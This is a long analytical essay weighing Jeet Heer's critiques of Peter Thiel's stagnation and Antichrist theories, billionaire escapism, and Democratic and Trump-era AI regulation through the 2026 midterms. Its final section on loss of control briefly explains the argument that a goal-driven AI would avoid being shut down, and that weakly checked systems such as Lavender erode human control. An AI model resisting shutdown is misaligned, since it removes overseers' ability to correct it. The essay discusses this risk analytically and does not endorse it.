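Heer calls the idea of stagnation "not an absurd one" and points out that the left has its own version. The historian Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Age of Extremes* (1994), and the economic historian Robert Brenner, in *The Economics of Global Turbulence* (2006), both describe a long downturn that began in the early 1970s. Brenner argues that as German and Japanese manufacturers caught up with American ones, the world had more factories than it could run profitably, so profits fell and firms invested less. In Heer's telling, American elites responded by rolling back workers' postwar gains, letting industry move abroad (notably to China), and giving more power to finance, which produced a series of bubbles.

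Heer thinks that, by comparison, Thiel's story about hippies "doesn't even pass the laugh test". Richard Nixon won in the 1960s, and Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher dominated what followed. Even their centre-left successors, Bill Clinton and Tony Blair, celebrated streamlined government. Reagan and Thatcher answered stagnation with deregulation and lower taxes for the rich, which is also what Thiel wants. Yet Thiel himself says stagnation is as bad as ever. Heer infers that these policies have failed, and that the rich are now toying with leaving instead. His examples are cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), seasteading (building libertarian communities at sea), colonies on Mars, and AI.

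### Growth, taxes and rules

Productivity growth did slow, at least in the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 2.8% a year from 1947 to 1973, then by little more than 1% a year for the rest of the 1970s and about 1.5% in the 1980s. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at 2.8% growth and in 50 years at 1.4%. Growth returned to roughly its old pace between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, as firms learned to use computers and the internet, then fell back to about 1.5% a year before the pandemic.

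Thiel is therefore right about the broad pattern, but "progress stopped" is far too strong. The University of Washington's *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) argues against him that small advances often add up to large ones, and that the internet and AI are reshaping whole economies. The revival of the 1990s supports this view, though the fact that it ended after a decade supports Thiel's.

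Heer's argument about taxes is strong. The top rate of federal income tax fell from 70% to 28% during Reagan's presidency, and productivity growth did not return to its post-war pace. It picked up later, after Clinton had raised the top rate to 39.6%, and faded in the years after George W. Bush cut it. Too much else was happening for this to prove that tax cuts do harm, but it gives little support to the idea that they end stagnation.

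Heer's argument about deregulation is much weaker. He writes that Thiel and his cohort "have gotten everything they want politically", and Thiel could fairly reply that they have not. The government removed many rules on airlines, trucking, telephones and banks from the late 1970s onwards, but rules on energy, medicine and building mostly tightened. Environmentalists could win fights over regulation even while losing most presidential elections. Nixon, whom Heer offers as proof that the hippies lost, created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. The same year he signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Nuclear plants became slower and more expensive to build, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and many cities made it harder to build homes. In 1973 the government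 banned civilian supersonic flight over land, which bears directly on Thiel's favourite example.

This version of Thiel's case also fits the uneven pace of progress. Programmers needed few permits, and computing advanced quickly. But computing may have been easier to improve, and Concorde burned so much fuel that it would have struggled under any rules. Growth also slowed in Western Europe and Japan at about the same time, although their laws differed from America's. That favours a shared cause, such as Brenner's industrial competition or the 1973 oil shock. Regulation probably explains part of the slowdown in particular industries, but it also brought benefits, such as cleaner air, that productivity figures do not include.

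Thiel's dates are a bigger problem. Isegoria's *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* (2014) quotes the writer Virginia Postrel's argument that Americans were already anxious about technology in the middle of the century. *Time* magazine warned in 1961 that automation was wiping out jobs, and at least nine episodes of the original *Star Trek* involved dangerous computers. In 1962, seven years before Woodstock, Congress began requiring drug makers to prove that their medicines worked.

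Thiel himself has since moved the turning point. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in the religious magazine First Things in late 2025, he and Sam Wolfe wrote that the atomic bomb ended an older faith in science and that "now the world sought the means to end science". This is a more serious explanation than blaming the hippies, because the bomb gave people good reason to be afraid. However, the quarter-century after Hiroshima was the best on record for American productivity. Thiel could plausibly say that fear takes decades to become law, but then Woodstock would explain very little of the stagnation.

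### Thunberg and the survival of the species

Heer writes that Thiel "refers to climate change activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist" and is "not being metaphorical". In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a false saviour who rules the world shortly before its end. The remark Heer quotes is more limited, because Thiel was comparing two kinds of person. He said that in the 17th century he could imagine someone like Dr. Strangelove, the mad scientist of the film, taking over the world, whereas in ours "it's far more likely to be Greta Thunberg". In a lecture that September, according to Gizmodo, he said that the Antichrist is "someone like Greta or Eliezer". D'Ancona reads Thiel much as Heer does, but puts it more carefully in *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, writing that Thiel thinks she "might well be" the Antichrist.

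Heer is right that Thiel takes the Antichrist seriously. The theologian Massimo Faggioli told the National Catholic Reporter that Thiel "truly believes that we are in the end times". But Thiel uses a category between literal identification and metaphor. Christian writers have long distinguished the final Antichrist from lesser figures who resemble or foreshadow him. In *Voyages to the End of the World*, Thiel and Wolfe cite Thomas Aquinas's Latin term for such figures and call a comic-book villain "a type of Antichrist". Thunberg seems to be another type. Thiel also jokes about the Antichrist, which makes his meaning harder to judge. In another interview with the Hoover Institution, he said that a novel whose Antichrist is a socialist senator from Vermont had made him "a little bit nervous about Bernie Sanders".

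The second passage concerns human survival. Douthat asked whether people in AI hoped to create a successor species or to merge with machines, and whether this worried Thiel. Thiel said "Um, yeah". Douthat suggested that Thiel would surely prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, and Thiel protested that the question contained many others. When Douthat asked directly whether the human race should survive, Thiel answered "Yes" and added that he would like us "to radically solve these problems".

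Heer prints the whole exchange, including Thiel's yes, so he does not mislead anyone about what Thiel said. But his conclusion that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are "sick of the human species" does not follow. Heer reports that Thiel went on to talk about solving death. Commonweal takes him to mean that he wants people to transcend their present form, not that he wants humanity to end. Thiel most likely paused because he was unsure whether people changed in this way would still count as the human race. Many readers would find that alarming in someone who invests in AI, even if he has no contempt for the species.

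### From Thiel to the billionaires

Heer's headline is about billionaires in general, and one interview isn't enough to support it. His other evidence is that Mark Zuckerberg had cut back his philanthropy in favour of scientific research, and that Bezos had more or less rented Venice for his wedding. But research may help the poor as much as charity does, and a huge wedding party doesn't suggest a withdrawal from human company. Andreessen fits the claim badly, because he hopes in his manifesto for a far larger human population.

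Heer's order of events doesn't fit Thiel very well either. Heer presents secession as what the rich are considering now that politics has failed, but Thiel was looking for ways out in 2009, seven years before he backed Trump. *Greta Thunberg is the Antichrist?* (Dolgert, 2026) summarises Thiel's essay from that year, "The Education of a Libertarian", in which he described democracy as a threat to freedom and placed his hopes in cyberspace, seasteading and outer space. Electoral politics therefore looks more like his second plan.

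Other critics give more evidence of a wider pattern. Rushkoff, in *‘We will coup whoever we want!’*, lists bunkers, private space programmes and schemes for longer life, and contrasts their owners with the tycoons of earlier gilded ages, who in his view still saw themselves as members of society. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife describes bunkers, floating cities and planetary colonies as "a kind of secular rapture" for the wealthy. These examples support the claim that some very rich technologists want escape routes that few other people could afford. That claim is narrower than Heer's, because a person can want an escape route without despising those who stay behind.

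### The Antichrist and world government

Thiel developed the remarks about Thunberg into a theory. He gave four private lectures in San Francisco in September 2025, and recordings soon reached the press. Tickets cost $200, according to Dolgert. He repeated the series in Rome in March 2026. The National Catholic Reporter notes that the Catholic universities first associated with the Rome lectures later denied any official involvement.

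Thiel begins with the real danger that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI might destroy civilisation. Frightened people will look for someone to control these technologies, but no single country can control a technology that others are free to develop. World government is therefore "the default political solution", as Thiel told Douthat in a remark that Lonsdale quotes in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*. Such a government would have no rival to check it, and its opponents would have nowhere to flee. It would also have to suppress new technology indefinitely, because any invention might be the fatal one. Thiel identifies this regime with the Antichrist, who arrives, in one of Paul's letters, when people are saying "Peace and safety". A mad scientist would frighten people, so the modern Antichrist is more likely to be someone who promises to protect them from science.

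*Voyages to the End of the World* presents the argument through four works of fiction. The clearest is Alan Moore's comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire fakes an alien invasion, killing millions of people in New York, and succeeds in uniting the Americans and Soviets under a world government. Thiel and Wolfe compare this with *One World or None?*, a 1946 film that called for worldwide control of atomic energy. They recast the secular choice between one world and none as a religious choice between the Antichrist and Armageddon. They say a Christian should answer "Neither" and pray for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities", but they don't explain how anyone would find this third way. Unlike Andreessen in his manifesto, they take the dangers of science seriously.

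The second essay, "The Pope and the Antichrist", appeared in *First Things* in July 2026. It is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI, who Thiel thinks believed he was living at the end of time. The National Catholic Reporter read it as hinting that Pope Francis was an Antichrist figure. But in the long extract in Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), Thiel raises that idea, then drops it and points instead to Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who sought world peace through a common ethic for all religions. Thiel's suspicion of Küng follows from his theory, since a shared ethic could prepare people to accept a shared ruler.

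Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, reads the essay as a portrait of a regulator who builds international rules by appealing to climate change and AI. That describes the lectures better than the extract, which never mentions AI. In the lectures, Thiel named Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone and whose institute Thiel once helped fund. According to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, Yudkowsky replied that authorities from several denominations did not consider Thiel's views compatible with conventional Christian belief.

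### What the theory implies for AI regulation

Thiel uses a different argument against regulation by a single country. At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026, he said that Pope Leo XIV, who had called in an encyclical for AI to be regulated, was "working for the Chinese Communists". He meant that the pope might persuade Americans to slow down but would not persuade China. The audience laughed, but Faggioli denies in Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race* that the remark was just off the cuff.

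Together the two arguments leave almost no room for regulation. They imply that China wins the race if America restrains only its own companies, and that an agreement to restrain both countries' companies would be a step towards the Antichrist. Thiel was still making the second argument in October 2026. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that he presented regulation as a step towards a "one world government" in closed-door talks in Nashville.

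Lichtenberg finds the theory's convenience "too perfect to ignore", since the people Thiel calls the Antichrist's unwitting helpers are those who would regulate his investments. That is a good reason to examine the theory closely, but it doesn't refute it. Faggioli, who is just as critical, thinks Thiel is sincere. Some proposals do fit Thiel's description. Yudkowsky has called for an international ban on training the most powerful AI systems, with air strikes on illegal data centres if necessary. It is reasonable to ask who would order the strikes and what else they might do with that power.

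The theory is much less convincing about ordinary rules. A law requiring a company to test its model before release doesn't need a world government, just as aircraft certification didn't. Treaties between rivals don't have to lead to one either. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear testing in 1963 and the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and they remained separate and hostile powers for another two decades. Thiel would need to show why agreements on AI would be more likely to lead to world government. He might argue that AI is easier to hide than a missile silo, so inspectors would need far more intrusive powers, but this argument about inspection would be stronger against some proposals than others.

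## Heer on AI regulation under Trump and the Democrats

In *Corporate Democrats Are Foolishly Surrendering the AI Fight* (Heer, 2025), published on 12 December 2025, Heer argues that Republicans under Trump have adopted Silicon Valley's agenda of minimal regulation, although most voters want AI regulated more. He thinks that Democrats could exploit this, but that their leaders in Congress follow the party's donors instead. He ends by predicting that until Democrats change their leadership "they won't be able to win on AI".

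### Trump's AI policy

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its rule on reporting safety tests. In July he announced an AI Action Plan. *The Great AI Grift* (Glickman, Kak and Myers West, 2026) describes the plan as a promise to have the government support data-centre construction and exports of American AI, and to stop agencies from using "woke" models. It adds that David Sacks, the venture capitalist who led Trump's AI policy, kept stakes in nearly 450 companies that the plan would help.

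The administration kept some safety work. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the government still has Biden's AI Safety Institute, which has been renamed twice. The Action Plan also proposed a centre where companies and agencies could share information about AI-related security threats.

The biggest fight was over preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws. Congress had passed no general law on AI, so most of the rules that technology companies disliked came from the states. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, and the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. Heer does not mention this vote, which fits badly with his account of a party that has embraced Silicon Valley's agenda. Some Republicans probably voted no only because the measure was already going to fail, but others had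 campaigned hard against it.

Trump then acted on his own, signing an order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, the day before Heer's article appeared. Vanden Heuvel and Nichols (2026), in *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity*, quote a *New York Times* report that the order let the attorney general sue states over such laws and told regulators to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the effect depends on the courts and on how much the states need the money. In March 2026 Trump proposed a national framework that would have Congress override the states instead.

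Heer is therefore right about Trump, and the December order would have been his best evidence. But Trump did not give every AI company what it wanted. On 27 February 2026, according to *AI and Its Discontents*, he and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain and barred it from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

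By October 2026 some Republicans had become more cautious about AI. The White House created a "Super Intelligence Force", which at its first meeting commissioned a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity, biosecurity and human control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

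### Voters and data centres

Heer's evidence about public opinion comes from a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025. Of the Americans surveyed, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, while 43% expected it to harm them personally and 24% expected to benefit. On regulation, 58% feared that the government would not go far enough and 21% that it would go too far. Heer reports these figures correctly, but Pew asked the questions in August 2024, so the answers can't be a reaction to Trump's policy. Pew also surveyed AI experts, and 56% of them feared too little regulation, so the public's view is hard to dismiss as ignorance.

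A poll like this doesn't show whether people's preferences affect their vote. For that, Heer relies on an article by Aaron Regunberg in *The New Republic* about the November 2025 elections. In New Jersey, Mikie Sherrill won the governorship after promising to freeze electricity rates, which had soared partly because of demand from data centres. Abigail Spanberger won in Virginia after pledging to make data centres "pay their own way". In Georgia, Democrats took about 60% of the vote for two seats on the commission that regulates electricity prices, after attacking "sweetheart deals" for big technology companies.

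Democrats did well almost everywhere that month, and New Jersey and Virginia had both voted for Harris a year earlier. Georgia is better evidence, because Trump had carried the state. But its commission had also approved a series of rate increases, and voters could punish it for those without having any opinion about AI. The results show that data centres had become a useful issue for Democrats. They are weaker evidence about the regulation of AI models, a different policy with different opponents.

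### Jeffries, Hochul and the donors

Heer accuses Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, of being "almost as enamored of AI as Trump is". In December 2025 Jeffries had announced a commission on AI. Heer quotes David Dayen of *The American Prospect*, who complained that Jeffries had put the caucus's most pro-business member on it, along with a friend of big tech who represented Silicon Valley. Heer adds that one member, Josh Gottheimer, owned more than $40 million of Microsoft stock, though he wrongly calls Gottheimer a representative from New York rather than New Jersey.

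A shareholding of that size is an obvious conflict of interest. Still, the commission could not pass laws, and not all its members were allies of the industry. Ted Lieu of California, another of its leaders, had signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Heer's other example is New York's RAISE Act, which the state legislature passed in June 2025 to make the largest AI developers guard against catastrophes. Citing Dayen again, Heer writes that Governor Kathy Hochul "completely rewrote" the bill in language favoured by technology interests that had recently held fundraisers for her. Hochul was still negotiating with the legislature when Heer wrote this, and she signed the act about a week later, after they agreed on amendments.

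The law New York finally enacted makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. But the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the legislature dropped a proposed ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The companies got much, but not all, of what they wanted, since the law resembles one California had passed a few months earlier and has a shorter reporting deadline. Heer doesn't show that the fundraisers caused the changes. Hochul may also have wanted to match California or avoid a lawsuit from Trump.

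Heer had been making the argument about donors for a year. In *The Democrats Will Keep Losing Until They Solve Their Plutocracy Problem* (Heer, 2024), he blames wealthy Democrats for Harris's defeat. He draws on reports in *The Atlantic* and *The New York Times* that Harris began as an economic populist and softened after business leaders complained. For example, she narrowed her plan to stop price gouging on groceries so that it applied only in emergencies. The investor Mark Cuban boasted of sending her campaign "a never-ending stream of texts and calls and emails" and of seeing his ideas turn up in her speeches.

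This is good evidence that donors changed Harris's policies, but weaker evidence that they cost her the election, because Heer concedes that her advertisements in swing states carried a populist message. Governing parties in many other countries also lost ground that year, after high inflation. In *The Democrats' Choice*, from February 2025, Heer applied the argument to technology money. According to The Nation's summary, the "party elite's dependency on Silicon Valley" was already undermining resistance to Musk.

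Heer's article on AI omits the best example of such money, the super PAC Leading the Future. It had started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hashim wrote at the time that it aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI. Janssen (2026), in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, describes a rival that soon followed, Public First Action, which was founded by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one and is partly funded by Anthropic. By October 2026 Leading the Future was reporting no new donations for the previous quarter, and Hashim and Irwin thought that groups favouring AI safety had become a major source of campaign money. By then, campaign money could have drawn a Democrat to either side of the debate over regulation.

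### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, apparently without first replacing their congressional leaders. WilmerHale counted 256 House seats for Democrats and 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats for Democrats and 44 for Republicans, with a few races undecided. Heer was wrong if he meant that the party needed new leaders to win elections in which AI was an issue.

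Democrats certainly campaigned on AI, but it is less clear that they won because of it. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes an analysis that found Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. He also reports that 40 of the 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against data centres. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democratic victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Regunberg evidently agrees, since *Big Tech Beatdown* (Regunberg, DaSilva and Smucker, 2026), a podcast episode for *The Nation*, is about the party's gains from campaigning against Big Tech.

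Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, disagrees and thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. That is strong evidence against calling it an AI election, but AI could still have mattered indirectly, because a voter worried about the electricity bill would probably tell a pollster that the main issue was the cost of living.

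The campaign also counts against Heer's view of the party. If donors controlled it as firmly as he suggests, fewer candidates would likely have attacked the industry. Economic populists also weren't the only winners. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, contrast Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive, with Adam Hamilton, who won in Kansas as a religious moderate. Heer could fairly reply that the party was slow to change. As late as September, his colleague Lehmann (2026), in *AI Is a Kitchen-Table Issue*, was still telling Democrats to start treating AI as one.

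Heer's forecast looks better if winning on AI means passing laws, because Democrats have not agreed on what to pass. One party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan." Progressives around Bernie Sanders want a moratorium on new data centres and protection for workers. Business-friendly Democrats prefer deals in which data centres compensate local communities. Others would begin with national disclosure rules like those in California and New York, or would require independent audits of the most powerful models.

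Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a strong law within months, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need only four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on a bill. Trump's veto is a much bigger obstacle. To override it with two-thirds of each house, Democrats would need 11 or 12 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a bill after a defeat this heavy, but this is a guess, because Trump is unpredictable.

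The result is bad for preemption, as Rijo (2026) argues in *Democrats win Congress*, but preemption is still possible. Trump's order against state laws did not need a vote in Congress, and Hashim expects even a strong federal law to override the states on some points.

### The bubble

Heer thought AI might become an even more useful issue for Democrats if the boom collapsed. He wrote that there are "good reasons to think AI is a bubble" and that a bailout of the industry would enrage voters.

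Demand for AI has since turned out to be real. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, more than 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Hashim and colleagues. Glickman, Kak and Myers West had written in April that AI companies were struggling to establish their business with corporate customers, but these figures make that hard to believe, at least of Anthropic.

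Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but this probably isn't proof of a bubble. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that the company had made an operating profit in the second quarter and that most of its third-quarter net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares. The third-quarter operating loss was only $567 million, on revenue of $17 billion.

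Anthropic's spending commitments are more worrying. The company had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. It can pay if revenue keeps growing quickly, but it may have trouble if growth stalls or voters stop the data centres. Technology shares fell sharply after the midterms because investors feared slower construction. Heer's suspicion was reasonable and could still prove correct, but the revenue makes it less likely that the whole boom rests on hype.

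### The executives divide

Heer opens his article with the cover of *Time* magazine, which had named "the architects of AI" its Person of the Year. The cover shows eight technology leaders sitting on a steel beam in place of the workers in a famous photograph from 1932. Heer treats them as a single group, "the Silicon Valley elite", that wants little regulation and has bought allies in both parties.

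Nine months later, four of the eight were asking for a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for one in September 2026, and Axios, in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk among his supporters. Trump replied in a post that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). In November Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a company's attempt to shape the rules for its own benefit.

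Heer could have anticipated the division, because Sacks had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, two months before the article. The tech right is also divided. Musk backed the slowdown, while Andreessen, who had written in his manifesto that slowing AI would lead to deaths, was funding the super PAC Leading the Future. OpenAI's leaders were on both sides too, since Brockman helped fund the super PAC.

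In Heer's defense, executives who ask for regulation may still want to write it themselves. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had been circulating a bill in Congress that safety advocates considered weaker than the main one already there. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that its wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

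Business interests still matter, but they differ between companies. The costly rules that Andreessen and Horowitz feared for start-ups might even help a large AI company by holding back its rivals. This doesn't mean that Amodei is insincere, but Heer's category of the Silicon Valley elite is too broad to predict who will support which law.

### Loss of control

Heer's 2025 article never mentions that people might lose control of AI systems. This is a strange omission, because the New York bill he defends covered harms that included a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human involvement.

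He did discuss the danger in *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* (Heer, 2026), an October 2026 column. It begins with Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. Heer then quotes Sacks and the left-wing writer Richard Seymour, who both think such fears serve the industry. Seymour argues that treating machines as if they had wills of their own hides the human purposes behind them.

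Heer sides with Seymour. He thinks talk of rogue AI helps people avoid thinking about harm from AI that is "fully obedient to its human masters". His example is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to draw up lists of people to kill, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Another system tracked the men on the lists so that the army could bomb them at home, often with their families. The army has denied that it uses AI to identify militants and has described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence.

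Heer is right that obedient AI can do terrible things, but he describes the danger of disobedient AI poorly. In his version, AI "develops consciousness" and decides that it wants to be free. The usual argument depends on neither. A system built to pursue a goal will tend to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal if it is off, and developers don't yet know how to ensure that a very capable system has the goal they intended. Corporate hype also doesn't explain well why Coxon quit his job, or why Hubinger admitted that his employer did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

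People also seem able to hold both worries at once. Anthropic, whose staff often talk about extinction, had lost its government contracts over limits on military use. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who proposed a national moratorium on new data centres with Sanders in March 2026, justified it by citing "the existential harm AI poses to our society". *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in *The Nation* a month before Heer's column, advised readers in its summary to "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively".

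Lavender is an ambiguous example of a machine under human control. Abraham's sources told him that officers often spent about 20 seconds approving a target, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The officers chose to accept those errors, which supports Heer's point about human responsibility. But they also relied on a system whose judgements they barely checked, which is one way safety researchers expect people to lose control.
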